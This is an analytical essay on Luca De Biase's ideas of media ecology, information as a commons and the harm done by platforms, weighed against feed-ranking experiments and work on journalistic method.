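# Luca De Biase on media ecology and knowledge ecology

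## What De Biase means by media ecology and knowledge ecology

Luca De Biase is an Italian journalist who writes about innovation and how digital media affect public life. In 2005 he founded Nòva, the innovation section of the financial daily Il Sole 24 Ore. He argues that the information a society relies on forms an environment, that people can damage or maintain this environment, and that democracy depends on its condition. He calls the subject media ecology (*ecologia dei media*), a name he took from North American scholars of the 1960s and 1970s, and he has developed it in books, a blog, a newsletter and university courses.

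De Biase combines reporting with public work. According to Re-Imagine Europa, a Brussels think tank, he chaired the Ahref Foundation, a research centre on the quality of information in digital media, from 2010 to 2014, and sat on the Italian Chamber of Deputies' commission on rights and duties on the internet. In 2016 the Media Ecology Association, the field's scholarly society, gave him its James W. Carey Award for journalism. Much of his writing on media ecology is in talks, posts and teaching notes, where he often states a principle without arguing for it.

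### Media as environments

Marshall McLuhan, the Canadian literary scholar who coined the slogan "the medium is the message", held in the 1960s that the form of a medium shapes a society more than any particular message does. He rejected the everyday view that a medium is a channel and that a good one carries messages without changing them. Neil Postman, an education scholar at New York University, turned McLuhan's idea into a field of study. His 1970 definition of media ecology, which appears in the Media Ecology Association's *What Is Media Ecology?*, is "the study of media as environments".

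Postman's example was the courtroom, where everyone knows the rules about who may speak, when and in what role. Books, radio and television also give people roles and limit what they can see and say, but people overlook these rules because they think of the medium as just a machine. Media ecologists try to make the rules explicit. In a later account, which Strate (2004) quotes, Postman started from the Petri dish, where a medium is a substance within which a culture grows. He replaced "substance" with "technology" to get the basic principle of the field, that a medium is a technology within which a culture grows. *Foundations of media Ecology* (2022), a history of the New York programme by one of its founders, starts from the same assumption and adds that studying such environments requires combining several disciplines.

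All this gave the field questions but little method. Christine Nystrom, in a 1973 dissertation at the same university, called media ecology a "preparadigmatic science" because its practitioners knew what interested them but had no coherent framework for it. Stephens (2014), in *Toward a More Substantive Media Ecology*, objects that "ecology" here is a metaphor, popularised mainly by Postman, and that it can get in the way of properly ecological thinking about communication. Both criticisms also apply to De Biase, since he adopted the metaphor along with the name.

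De Biase gives his fullest definition of media ecology in a conference speech, *Lyon. Vivre par(mi) les écrans. The challenge of context* (2022). He describes media ecology as concerned less with messages or single technologies than with people's relationships to their contexts, their technologies and the large stories they live by. In his account, these relationships are structured by platforms, which consist of data, algorithms and interfaces, and by narratives, which consist of stories, frames and images. He regards neither as neutral, since both encourage some behaviour and some ways of seeing at the expense of others.

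Postman would probably have agreed up to this point, but he and De Biase differ on how much a medium can do. Mishra (2022), in *The Postman always rings twice*, recalls Postman's example of the printing press, a new medium that "changes everything". De Biase disputes that phrase with a story. At a Paris press conference in late 1998, John Chambers, then head of the network equipment maker Cisco, announced that the internet changes everything. De Biase asked him whether every revolution does not have its counter-revolution, and Chambers called the question interesting and promised to look into it. In 2022 De Biase gave his own answer, that "nothing changes everything". He says consequences follow from the cultural models with which people conceive, build and adopt a technology, not from the technology itself.

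This matters because if the medium fixed the outcome, rules and civic habits could do little about it. Postman himself gives De Biase some support. In a passage that Mishra quotes, Postman warns that people come to regard cars, television and newspapers as gifts of nature, forget that somebody made them in a particular political setting, and so find them hard to modify or control.

### Good and bad information

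De Biase wants to evaluate the effects of media as well as describe them. In the case of television and election campaigns, that means saying whether the campaigns got better or worse, as well as how they changed. In November 2025 he spoke at the Fondazione Bruno Kessler (FBK), a research institute in Trento. FBK's *Those who speak poorly, think poorly and live poorly* (2025) summarizes his view that the quality of information is "nourishment" for democratic debate. The comparison with food is apt in at least one respect, since people can have plenty of either and still lack quality.

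The reasoning is easiest to follow in *For a better curated media environment*, a short post from December 2016 (De Biase, 2016). De Biase starts from institutions, which let citizens decide by deliberation and voting instead of by violence. Citizens who know and accept those institutions can disagree as much as they like, because they still "live in the same reality". When passions define what people take to be real, people lose that common reality, and with it democracy, or at least the fuller kind he has in mind. So somebody has to look after the infosphere, the philosopher Luciano Floridi's word for the environment made up of information. De Biase writes that understanding media ecology helps people do so.

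Media ecologists disagreed about moral judgement before De Biase. Postman told the Media Ecology Association's first convention that its founders had been moralists from the beginning, and he thought that the interaction between people and media could help a culture keep a "symbolic balance". McLuhan, by contrast, complained that a moral point of view too often replaces understanding in matters of technology. De Biase is on Postman's side, but he judges something narrower. Postman worried about how a medium affected a culture's habits of mind, while De Biase asks whether citizens have good enough information to make decisions. He answers this question by the standards of journalism. At FBK he called journalism an "artisan version" of the scientific method, in which journalists verify, document, consult independent sources and explain any conflicts of interest.

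De Biase's second standard concerns the structure of the system rather than the accuracy of what circulates in it. In the Lyon speech, he calls a media ecosystem healthier when it has "infodiversity", by analogy with biodiversity, and when the relations between species limit the power of each, so that none dominates. He considers symbiosis good and describes parasites that kill their host as not particularly productive.

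A media system can meet one of these standards and fail the other. A country with hundreds of small outlets may circulate a lot of rubbish, while a single dominant broadcaster may report accurately for decades. De Biase seems aware of the difficulty, since he adds that diversity is creative rather than divisive only if people share some common ground. But he does not say how to measure infodiversity or how large a company must be to count as dominant, so readers know what to look at but have to judge it by intuition.

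De Biase also offers little evidence for the link between good information and working democracy. At FBK he spoke of a close correlation between using quality information and voting, but cited no study. Even a strong correlation would leave the direction of causation open. Good reporting may lead people to vote, or people who already plan to vote may be more likely to follow the news.

Fausto Colombo, a media scholar at the Università Cattolica in Milan, uses the same name for a different programme. In his 2020 book *Ecologia dei media: Manifesto per una comunicazione gentile* (a manifesto for kind communication), he distinguishes two meanings of "ecological". The first is modelled on ecology as a science: a researcher describes the media as a whole, follows their evolution and studies how they affect human life. The second is care for an environment under threat. Colombo concedes that the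 second meaning is scientifically less correct, but he keeps it because it has become accepted in ordinary language. De Biase also uses both meanings, but he rarely signals when he switches between them. In the Lyon speech, he moves within a few paragraphs from how the media system works to what would make it healthy.

Colombo's concerns are broader and more personal than De Biase's. He worries about hate speech and baseless claims, but also about being always connected, the need to show oneself, and a sense of time that speeds up until some people cannot bear it. He calls for kindness because he sees communication as a human resource that people degrade by how they treat one another. De Biase focuses more on whether citizens can decide well, and he puts more of the blame on platform companies and their incentives. A public debate that was rude but well informed would satisfy De Biase but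 not Colombo. Someone could also accept Postman's description of media as environments and reject both programmes.

### Knowledge ecology

De Biase does not seem to call his own work "knowledge ecology" (*ecologia della conoscenza*). The motto on his blog is "Knowledge and happiness economy / Media and information ecology", and the festival Dialoghi di Pistoia similarly describes the blog as being about the knowledge economy and the ecology of the media. Aspenia Online's *Luca De Biase* lists the subjects he has taught under separate titles, Knowledge Management at the University of Pisa and Media Ecology on a master's course elsewhere.

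"Knowledge ecology" is best taken as a description of three strands of De Biase's work together: media ecology, the knowledge economy and knowledge management. It covers how people produce, check, share and use knowledge, as well as the media that carry it. This description is fair because De Biase himself connects the strands in the notes for his Pisa course.

De Biase (2024), in *Knowledge Management*, takes from Alfred Korzybski, a Polish-American writer on language, the idea that the brain knows very little of the outside world and draws inner maps of it, some more accurate than others. People build these maps out of language. From Postman he takes the idea that the structure of language, and therefore of the media, controls the quality of people's thinking. A medium amplifies some aspects of reality, cuts others off, and rewards certain kinds of relationship. De Biase then argues that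 all knowledge is connected in some way to its being shared, so thinking about how people share knowledge means thinking about the knowledge itself. He concludes that managing an organisation's knowledge "becomes the care of the media ecology" inside it.

De Biase divides a company's knowledge work into creating, storing, finding, transferring and applying knowledge. He tells his students that the tools a firm chooses for each step affect how its people think as well as how fast they work. A document that is well archived and easy to find is still worth nothing if nobody can understand it or nobody passes it on. All of these steps affect the company's decisions, which will be no better than the knowledge they start from.

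The weakest part is the claim about sharing. De Biase supports it with the cognitive scientists Steven Sloman and Philip Fernbach, who argue that individuals keep very little detail in their heads and rely on what other people know. This is a good reason to think of knowledge as a community's possession, but it doesn't show that the medium determines what the community ends up knowing, and media ecology depends on that second claim. The idea is also hard to extend from a company to a democracy. A company has managers who can choose its media and who suffer if they choose badly, but a democracy has no one in that position, so De Biase has to look for a substitute in civic media and knowledge commons, the facts and knowledge that a community holds and maintains together.

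### From *Cambiare pagina* to *Homo pluralis*

De Biase gave *Cambiare pagina* (2011) the subtitle *Per sopravvivere ai media della solitudine*, roughly "how to survive the media of loneliness". He later assigned the book to students as reading on what sets digital media apart. In his notes for a 2016 course at Bocconi University in Milan, he writes that scarcity has moved from the supply side (space, memory and processing power) to the demand side (time, attention and relevance). Newspaper editors had to ration pages, but now readers have to ration their own time and attention, and whoever helps them do it has power over what they see.

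*Homo pluralis. Essere umani nell'era tecnologica* (2015) discusses how people should live in such an environment. This account is based on the publisher's summary and one review, which quotes the book in several places. The summary, from Codice Edizioni, opens with automated financial markets, friendships that run through Facebook likes, and platforms that impose their algorithms while gathering data on their users. De Biase responds that people need to become citizens of the digital environment, aware of how it works and ready to bring their own creativity, intelligence and ethics to it. He rejects both the optimism of technology enthusiasts and the alarm of those who would rather have done without the machines.

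The word "citizen" matters because it implies having some say in the rules of the place, whereas optimists and alarmists both tend to assume that technology arrives and people put up with it or enjoy it. De Biase made a similar point to his Bocconi students a year later, telling them that innovation is "a process, it is not a given" and that to be happy in the infosphere, people need to be actors in it rather than an audience.

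Lorenzo Matteoli (2016), who reviewed *Homo Pluralis* in the architecture journal *Techne*, says its crucial question is what happens if technology changes the infosphere faster than people can learn to understand it, control it and use it well. De Biase's hope rests on a distinction between collective and plural intelligence. He calls collective intelligence flat. It belongs to the mass and pulls everyone towards the average, and he sees it in recent politics, in the way information reaches voters and in the use of opinion polls. Plural intelligence keeps the differences between people and makes use of them. Present platforms favour collective intelligence. To support plural intelligence, platform designers, whom De Biase calls "knights", would have to imagine different narratives for the platforms and resist the market and the people who pay them.

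De Biase also thinks people need a better sense of time. He takes the idea that any society changes on several timescales at once from Fernand Braudel, the French historian who supervised his dissertation. The week's events happen within cycles of years or decades, and those cycles happen within structures of geography and culture that hardly change for centuries. Someone who keeps the slower timescales in mind is less likely to be carried away by the latest product launch. The phrase "nothing changes everything" probably comes from this idea.

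Matteoli liked the book but said it was so dense with information, concepts and suggestions that it was hard to reach a critical conclusion about it. He called the multiple durations easy to grasp intuitively but hard to analyse. His main doubt, raised at the end, was about politics. He saw vague leadership and a connected, creative generation coming up behind it, and wondered whether De Biase's *homines plurales*, the plural humans of the title, would be there and competent when their turn came. Then he wondered whether this was already happening. He did not press De Biase on why the owners of a profitable platform would rebuild it around plural intelligence, the question De Biase most needs to answer to support the book's programme.

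De Biase has not kept strictly to the distinction either. In the 2024 Pisa notes, De Biase uses "collective intelligence" approvingly for what a well-run organisation makes possible, drawing on the management scholar Thomas Malone. De Biase still uses "plural" there, but to describe people, who are neither isolated individuals nor a mass, since their identities form in families, companies and states. It is less clear than it was in 2015 whether a platform could be plural, and how anyone would tell.

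In the introduction to *Homo pluralis*, De Biase writes that humans are better than computers at asking questions, a line Matteoli puts at the start of his review. Computers are faster, De Biase adds, but humans can go further. In 2015 this was almost self-evident, because search engines did nothing until somebody typed a query. It is much less obvious in 2026. AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, write and run the code for experiments, and propose hypotheses on request, so they can clearly produce well-formed research questions.

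Still, many of the celebrated results solve problems that people had posed long before, and people usually choose what the systems work on. The part of De Biase's claim that remains is about which questions deserve the effort and who gets to decide. That may be all he needs for an argument about citizenship, since a public that lets others choose its questions has given something up even if the answers are excellent. The claim that humans are able to ask *better* questions would need some measure of a good question, and Matteoli reports none.

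### The courses, the award and the newsletter

The Bocconi course consisted of six ninety-minute lessons in English, held from 8 February to 7 March 2016. Todesco, in *Discussing Information in the Digital Age*, reports that De Biase planned to open each lesson with one "challenging word" and build the discussion from it. The words were infosphere, future, innovation, happiness, platform and rights. De Biase copied his definition of media ecology from Wikipedia, according to which technology "controls virtually all walks of life". That claim is much stronger than anything he defends in his own voice, and it fits badly with a course meant to turn students into active participants. His notes on power are more his own. He writes that once machines record everything, power passes from those who decide what to write down to those who write the algorithms that manage the record.

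De Biase gave his James W. Carey Award speech at the University of Bologna on 25 June 2016, two days after Britain voted to leave the European Union. The speech was very likely the 2016 lecture listed as "A Few Comments on Fact Checking" in the university's *Media Ecology for Life Quality Series*, which began that year with the Media Ecology Association's convention in Bologna.

In a post written just afterwards, *Facts and cats. For State of the net 2016*, De Biase (2016) takes Brexit and the American campaign as signs that facts were ceasing to be shared. He quotes Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan's remark that everyone is entitled to his own opinion but not his own facts, though he admits that the attribution is uncertain. Technology, he says, did not cause the crisis. He argues that understanding facts requires understanding the relations between them, which requires understanding media,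 which in turn requires understanding society, "and viceversa". He knows this is circular, and he calls the situation a mess rather than a problem because problems have solutions and a mess can only have a map. He still ends by proposing that people do for the media environment what they have already done for the natural one.

Since then the emphasis has moved from mapping to repair. De Biase's newsletter, also called *Media Ecology*, has the motto "knowledge commons have consequences". In "Free the media", a recent issue that Reletter's *Media Ecology* lists as a first chapter, he writes that the media system should be a pillar of democracy but has become "inefficient and polluted" over the first quarter of this century.

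## How platforms and their incentives degrade information

De Biase calls the media world "a polluted ecosystem". He made the case most fully at FBK in November 2025, in conversation with Riccardo Gallotti, who heads a lab at the institute's Center for Digital Society. The steps of the argument are scattered over several answers, and a few of them come from Gallotti's questions or from FBK's summary. In order, they run roughly like this:

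1. Platforms select what people see, mainly through recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses and orders posts for each user.
2. The design of platforms rewards whatever wins attention and prestige.
3. Readers cannot easily tell good information from bad.
4. Poor information therefore displaces good information.
5. Distrust, polarisation and abstention from voting follow.

De Biase calls the recommendation algorithm "central" and says that platforms do an editor's job, a responsibility he thinks the EU's Digital Services Act rightly gives them. Gallotti described interfaces that push people to collect followers and judge every message until everyone feels like an expert. De Biase did not respond to this directly, but he probably agrees, since a newsletter issue of his listed on Reletter describes social media as increasingly about "personalities promoting themselves to an audience".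 He also said at FBK that the distinction between advertising and editorial content has disappeared.

De Biase blames all this on the people who built the platforms this way and carried on after they discovered the harm. This fits his view that "nothing changes everything", since people can rebuild what they chose to build. The charge that they carried on is more serious, and it depends on what the companies knew. De Biase gave no evidence for it at FBK, but in 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, released internal documents in which staff warned that a change to the feed was rewarding outrage.

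Others have reached a similar diagnosis. *Fractured reality* (2026), a report from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, lists three main threats to democratic information: technology that exploits human attention, the platforms' business models, and geopolitics. Pezzoli's *L'ecosistema mediale digitale tra disinformazione e alfabetizzazione algoritmica* (2025) also treats disinformation as a structural result of the attention economy. So the argument is common in Europe, but this agreement is weak evidence that its causal steps are right.

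### Adverse selection

FBK's summary of the talk mentions "a sort of adverse selection of information", which would explain how readers' uncertainty could lead to worse information. The phrase does not appear in any of the answers FBK attributes to De Biase, so it may be the institute's wording.

In adverse selection, poor goods drive out good ones because buyers cannot tell them apart. The economist George Akerlof described it in 1970 in "The Market for 'Lemons'", using second-hand cars. Sellers know whether a car is sound and buyers do not, so buyers offer a price that suits an average car. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep them. The average car on sale is now worse, so buyers lower their offers and more owners withdraw. In the extreme case nobody trades, even though many people would have bought a good car at a fair price.

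The same logic applies to news, as in this example with invented figures. A checked article costs 100 euros to produce and an unchecked one costs 10. Each gets 8,000 views, and each view earns 0.01 euro in advertising, so both bring in 80 euros. The checked article loses 20 euros and the unchecked one makes 70. A publisher who keeps checking will eventually run out of money. If readers could recognise the checked article and it earned 0.015 euro per view, it would bring in 120 euros and make a profit of 20.

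In this example, recognition saves the checked article but doesn't make it more profitable than the unchecked one, which still makes 70 euros. The checked article would need to earn more than 0.021 euro per view to beat that. A publisher interested only in profit would keep skipping the checks unless readers who could spot the unchecked article also stopped clicking on it.

They might not stop, because people click on things they know to be rubbish. That makes the comparison with used cars shaky, since nobody wants a bad car. De Biase's own written account does not depend on readers being fooled. In *The risky weaponization of ESG and other media ecology problems*, an undated article for the OECD Forum, he writes that platforms reward messages that catch attention "regardless of how they catch it". Recommendation algorithms then amplify those messages, and their authors gain followers. His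 example is Elon Musk's attack on a stock index of companies rated on environmental, social and governance (ESG) standards, after the index dropped Tesla. De Biase sees in such disputes a proven technique of defying convention, winning over critics of the establishment, and splitting the public by political tribe.

Someone can recognize a post as a provocation and still reply to it, and the algorithm counts the reply. If that is the main problem, better labels would help less than Akerlof's model implies. Some evidence suggests that readers can judge more than they seem to. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) draws on an analysis in which prompting people to think about accuracy cut their intention to share misinformation by about 10 percent and hardly affected their intention to share mainstream news. Readers could not have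 responded so selectively if they had no idea which was which, so many apparently can tell the difference but don't bother to.

Pollution is a different mechanism. Economists call it a negative externality, meaning harm to people outside a transaction, as when a factory pollutes a river that others drink from. Biondo (2023), in *Mercato delle idee e fake news*, analyses fake news in these terms. The writer and the reader of a false story may both be satisfied with it, while other people are affected by how misled readers vote. Biondo discusses taxation and "indirect" regulation as remedies, and both make sense for an externality even if every reader is well informed. De Biase and FBK between them use the terms hidden quality, attention and pollution as though they described one process. All three mechanisms could operate at once, but they call for different remedies.

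In *Can media pluralism be harmful to news quality*, Innocenti offers a rival explanation that challenges De Biase's ideal of "infodiversity". In Innocenti's economic model, having many news sources lowers the quality of information because people sort themselves into echo chambers. De Biase sees part of this danger. He likes the idea of multiplying platforms but worries that it could produce a split between "relatively healthy spaces and net slums".

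### What feed experiments have found

For years the best evidence was against the claim that feed algorithms cause political polarisation. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta changed the Facebook and Instagram feeds of consenting users. They replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one, removed reshared posts, or showed less from like-minded sources. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

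*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason why. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned active American users of X to its algorithmic feed or to a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. The experiment lasted about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed it. About three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could separately measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

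Switching the algorithm off had no effect on political attitudes, as in the Meta studies. Switching it on moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, a small effect by the usual conventions. For instance, the share of users with a negative view of Ukraine's president was 7.4 percentage points higher. Gauthier and colleagues think the asymmetry arises because the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. The Meta studies could have missed such an effect because they only removed the algorithm from people who already had it. But the result for switching it on comes from only 1,206 users, all previously on the chronological feed, who may differ from other users in unmeasured ways.

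This evidence supports De Biase's view of selection. What a platform chooses to show can change what people think, and the effect can continue after that selection ends. It is less clear that the change was for the worse, because a conservative opinion is not in itself bad information. The same question would arise if opinions had moved as far in a liberal direction.

The researchers' findings about what appeared in the feeds are more relevant to De Biase. Posts from news organisations made up about 27 percent of the chronological feed and 11 percent of the algorithmic one. Entertainment rose from 42 to 52 percent, and posts from political activists rose from about 22 to 27 percent. The posts the algorithm picked also had several times as many likes, reposts and comments. This displacement of news would strongly support De Biase's argument if news organisations always provided good information,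 but they don't always do so.

Falsehoods are a smaller part of the problem than the word "pollution" implies. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) cites growing evidence that most users seldom see untrustworthy content. On X, at least, news lost space, and entertainment gained more of it than activism did. That fits "distraction", one of the symptoms on FBK's list, better than it fits widespread falsehood.

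The evidence on polarisation is mixed. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did find an effect in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, which *Science* published in 2025. They recruited 1,256 American X users in the summer of 2024 and used a browser extension to rearrange their feeds for a week. A language model picked out posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules. Users who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and users who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. Both estimates have wide margins of error, and the true effects could be close to zero.

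The two experiments are compatible. Piccardi and colleagues deliberately changed one kind of content, while Gauthier and colleagues compared the feeds X actually offered. Hostile posts can therefore make people more hostile even if X's algorithm has not done so overall. Piccardi and colleagues also found that hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones, which seems to count against the idea that the worst material attracts the most attention. However, Stray and colleagues cite a field experiment in which toxic content increased engagement, so the question remains open.

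Stray and colleagues ran the largest and longest of these tests. From September 2024 to February 2025, they assigned 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit to a control group or one of five alternative feed rankings. Across all five, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings towards the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, roughly the average American increase over two and a half years. These effects are small, though the researchers could not change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling.

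One of the rankings is close to a direct test of De Biase's comparison between information and nourishment. It added posts from 95 credible news sources of varied politics, which made up as much as 15 percent of the feed. Polarisation fell by 0.044 standard deviations, but people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Their knowledge of the news did not measurably improve, although De Biase's argument depends most on better information producing better informed citizens. Perhaps they scrolled past the new posts or already knew what was in them.

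The experiment also complicates his account of incentives. The new rankings cut daily use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes and of Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but increased use of X by 0.32 minutes. If a less divisive feed barely reduces the time people spend on a platform, or even increases it, then the decisions of the people in charge matter more, and commercial pressure less, than De Biase thinks, which strengthens his case for blaming those people.

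Experiments and simulations also give mixed results. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) describes a controlled experiment in which the combination of rewarding engagement and personalising results made audiences more polarised. By contrast, in the simulations of *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality* (2026), replacing a newest-first feed with a "hot" ranking slightly raised the average quality of what users saw. On a network built like Facebook, it rose from 0.41 to 0.48. De Biase wants both quality and diversity, but the ranking reduced diversity by concentrating attention on fewer messages.

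Experiments on individuals may also miss effects on the whole system, which De Biase mostly talks about. In the model from *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, a chronological feed makes the overall debate less segregated, even though individual attitudes hardly change in field experiments. Outsiders can now study X's feed more directly. According to the references in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), xAI released the code in January 2026 and the ranking weights in August.

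None of this work tests adverse selection, which concerns producers. To test it, researchers would have to follow publishers for years and find out whether those that check their work close, or stop checking, because of how platforms rank them. Many newspapers have closed since the 1990s, but they were also losing classified advertising to websites, which would have hurt them however well platforms ranked news.

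### Information and voting

De Biase sees a close correlation between quality information and voting. He cited no study for it, but there is some causal evidence for a related claim. In "The Effect of Newspaper Entry and Exit on Electoral Politics" (2011), Matthew Gentzkow, Jesse Shapiro and Michael Sinkinson compared turnout in American counties just before and after a daily newspaper opened or closed, using data from 1869 to 2004. They found that one additional newspaper raised turnout by about 0.3 percentage points, and that most of the effect came from the first paper in a market.

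So the link is probably more than a correlation, but it's between voting and having a newspaper of any quality. Many of the papers in the early decades were openly partisan, and De Biase would hardly call them quality information. They may have brought people to the polls because they took sides.

De Biase says hyperpolarisation has led many people to conclude that politicians are "all the same" and that it is better to stay at home on election day. But people in a polarised country usually think the parties are very different, which gives them a reason to vote. In the very polarised American election of 2020, about two thirds of eligible people voted, the highest share in more than a century. De Biase could reply that constant conflict excites committed voters and disgusts everyone else. That may well be true in some countries, but polarisation would then both raise and lower turnout, and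 he would need evidence about which effect is larger.

### 2016 as the Chernobyl of the media

At FBK, De Biase called 2016 "the Chernobyl of the media". He said reality exploded when Brexit converged with the Facebook and Cambridge Analytica scandal, which paved the way for Trump. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that worked for Trump's 2016 campaign, obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users, most without their consent.

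De Biase presumably means the company's conduct, since the scandal came too late to have paved the way for an election in 2016. *The Guardian* had reported on the company's use of Facebook data in December 2015, but the affair became a worldwide scandal only in March 2018, after a former employee, Christopher Wylie, spoke to the press. Nobody has shown that the company's targeting changed the result. Britain's data protection regulator concluded in 2020 that the company had played no part in the Brexit campaign beyond some initial enquiries.

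The comparison works better as a point about responsibility. Soviet officials knew of flaws in the reactor's design before the accident and did not tell the operators. Facebook learned in 2015 that Cambridge Analytica had the data, and most of the affected users found out in 2018. De Biase condemns this kind of behaviour when he blames those who carried on after they discovered the harm.

The comparison with Chernobyl explains causes poorly. Chernobyl was one explosion at one plant, and scientists could measure the radiation it released. The votes of 2016 had many causes, including immigration, wages and dislike of the candidates, and no instrument can measure how much bad information contributed. In 2016 De Biase wrote of "the end of facts as commons" and listed people's complaints about facts, among them that there were too many and that it was hard to tell which were true. Nine years later,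 at FBK, he gave much more weight to the platforms.

### Who decides what is clean

Describing information as polluted presupposes a clean state, which information has never had. Nineteenth-century newspapers, for example, printed many made-up stories. With a river, a chemist can measure the mercury, and people with very different views agree that less is better. If no past condition of information can serve as the standard, somebody has to define one, and whoever does gains power over what others may say. A government could call its critics polluters and justify silencing them as cleaning up.

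The anthropologist Mary Douglas argued in the 1960s that dirt is "matter out of place", so that calling something dirty defends a particular social order. Boccia Artieri (2022), in *Ecologia dei media e pratiche di digital pollution*, takes a socio-anthropological approach to digital pollution and connects it to maintaining social order. This connection matters when De Biase describes the people who compile the ESG index as technical referees and Musk's attack on them as a threat to common ground. What counts as a responsible company is partly a political question, and someone could object to the index in good faith. De Biase concedes that "everything is questionable" but still sides with the referees.

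De Biase has a reasonable reply, though he does not present it as one. His standard at FBK was mostly about method, meaning the checking and sourcing he expects of journalists. By that standard, a fabricated report is pollution even if it happens to be true, while an error that survives careful checking is an honest mistake. People who disagree about immigration or taxes can still agree on whether a reporter called a second source. He also says that solutions should be systemic rather than target "individual pollutant messages", which leaves less room for censorship.

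This answers a good part of the objection, though it does less well when the method itself requires a judgement about substance. De Biase says that journalists must keep things in proportion, as in climate science, where 99 percent of scientists agree and equal time for the other 1 percent misleads the public. The rule is sound, but to apply it an editor has to know who counts as a climate scientist and what they agree on. That is easy with climate change and was much harder in the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, when experts disagreed about masks and an editor who followed the majority could have been wrong.

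## Civic norms and rules for a shared information environment

De Biase wants people to treat facts as a shared resource that they have to look after. In a 2016 post, he reports complaints that there are too many facts, that it is hard to tell which are true, and that facts lose value when people no longer see them the same way. He asks for "a commons of fact", so that everybody can live "at least a bit of his life" in a world where everyone has the same facts. This aim is modest, because people could still live mostly among those who agree with them, as long as they shared enough to make public decisions together.

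### Facts as a commons

The idea goes back to an essay for Edge, a website that asked scientists and writers one question a year. The question for 2014 was which scientific idea was ready for retirement, and De Biase (2014) answered with *The Tragedy Of The Commons*. The biologist Garrett Hardin had argued in 1968 that people who share a pasture will ruin it, because each herder keeps the whole profit from an extra cow but shares the damage from overgrazing with the others. Hardin thought only private ownership or state control could prevent this.

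De Biase replies by citing Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who found many communities that had shared forests, pastures and irrigation systems without exhausting them. He lists the conditions she thought they needed: clear law, democratic decision-making, local means of settling disputes, and no conflict with other levels of government. He calls the internet "the biggest commons of knowledge in history". He says that giant companies and secret services can overexploit it but that its ruin is not inevitable, and he cites Wikipedia as evidence that people can manage such a commons well.

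A reader called Sharper objected on Twitter that an internet standard is not a commons, because everyone can use it without affecting anyone else's use. In *Internet as commons*, De Biase (2014) answered that knowledge commons exist but differ from traditional ones. Sharper commented that this was the only point of the objection.

They agreed rather quickly, given that the difference matters. Economists call something a common-pool resource if each person's use leaves less for others and it is hard to keep people out. Fish in the open sea meet both conditions, but facts meet only the second. In his reply, De Biase cited a book on knowledge commons that includes a chapter by Peter Levine. Levine quotes Thomas Jefferson's remark that whoever receives an idea from him does so "without lessening mine".

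One way to avoid the difficulty is to define a commons as a way of governing a resource, as Madison, Frischmann and Strandburg (2019) do in *Knowledge commons*. They use the term for "institutionalized sharing of resources among members of a community". Under this definition, a community only needs rules for producing and sharing facts, whether or not facts can run out. Wikipedia is then a commons, and so are universities, which Madison and colleagues trace back roughly a thousand years. A country's public debate probably isn't one, since nobody agreed to its rules and nobody can expel the people who break them.

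If using facts doesn't exhaust them, the damage must have another source, and De Biase's three complaints point to different ones. The complaint that there are too many facts is about attention, which does run out. When a reader gives an hour to one publisher, no other publisher can have it. Publishers competing for that hour are in much the same position as Hardin's herders.

The complaint about telling true from false concerns the upkeep of the shared information environment. Suppose a reporter spends two days in a court archive to correct a false story. Her employer pays for her time, but every reader and rival newsroom can use the correction for free. Each newsroom would rather have somebody else do the checking, so too little of it gets done. Hess and Ostrom (2003), in *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities*, describe this problem for commons in general. Drawing up rules and monitoring compliance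 benefit everyone in the community, including those who did not help. A community that escapes Hardin's trap therefore still has to persuade somebody to do the monitoring.

De Biase's remaining complaint, that people no longer see facts the same way, fits the pasture analogy worst. Each extra cow makes a pasture worse, but an unemployment figure becomes more useful with each person who accepts it, because people can then argue about what to do instead of about the number. In this respect facts are more like a language, which De Biase told Sharper might count as a commons, though he wasn't sure. Checking a figure is therefore not enough to make it shared, because half the country may still reject it even if it is accurate.

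Ostrom's successes also came mostly from communities whose members could watch one another. *Governing Misinformation in Everyday Knowledge Commons* collects ten case studies of online and offline communities that deal with questions of truth and credibility. A study in the same tradition, *Co-constructing Misinformation and Community*, concludes that moderators cannot remove every falsehood and should separate the harmful ones from the rest, using rules that match the community's own norms. This is sensible advice for a forum, but if every community sets its own norms, a country could end up with many well-run communities that share few facts with one another, which is the situation De Biase was complaining about.

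### The journalist's method

To address the problem of upkeep, De Biase proposes a method that anyone can follow. In November 2016 he spoke at Glocalnews, a journalism festival in Varese. According to VareseNews' *Qualità dell'informazione, questo è il problema* (2016), the talk's premise was that information needed more accuracy, transparency, independence, legality and completeness, and the method for achieving this was "still partly to be written". Nine years later, at FBK, he listed actions ranging from verifying to explaining conflicts of interest, and added that journalists must report in proportion.

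The later list is more useful because actions are easier to check than qualities. An editor can check whether a reporter called a second source, but nobody can certify that an article is complete. Proportion is the exception, since it requires a judgement about the whole subject.

De Biase's comparison with the scientific method holds for the basic habit of showing evidence so that others can test it, but less well for the testing itself. Scientists have a professional reason to repeat one another's experiments, while newspapers seldom report a rival's story again from scratch. Journalists also promise anonymity to some sources, and readers then have to trust the reporter.

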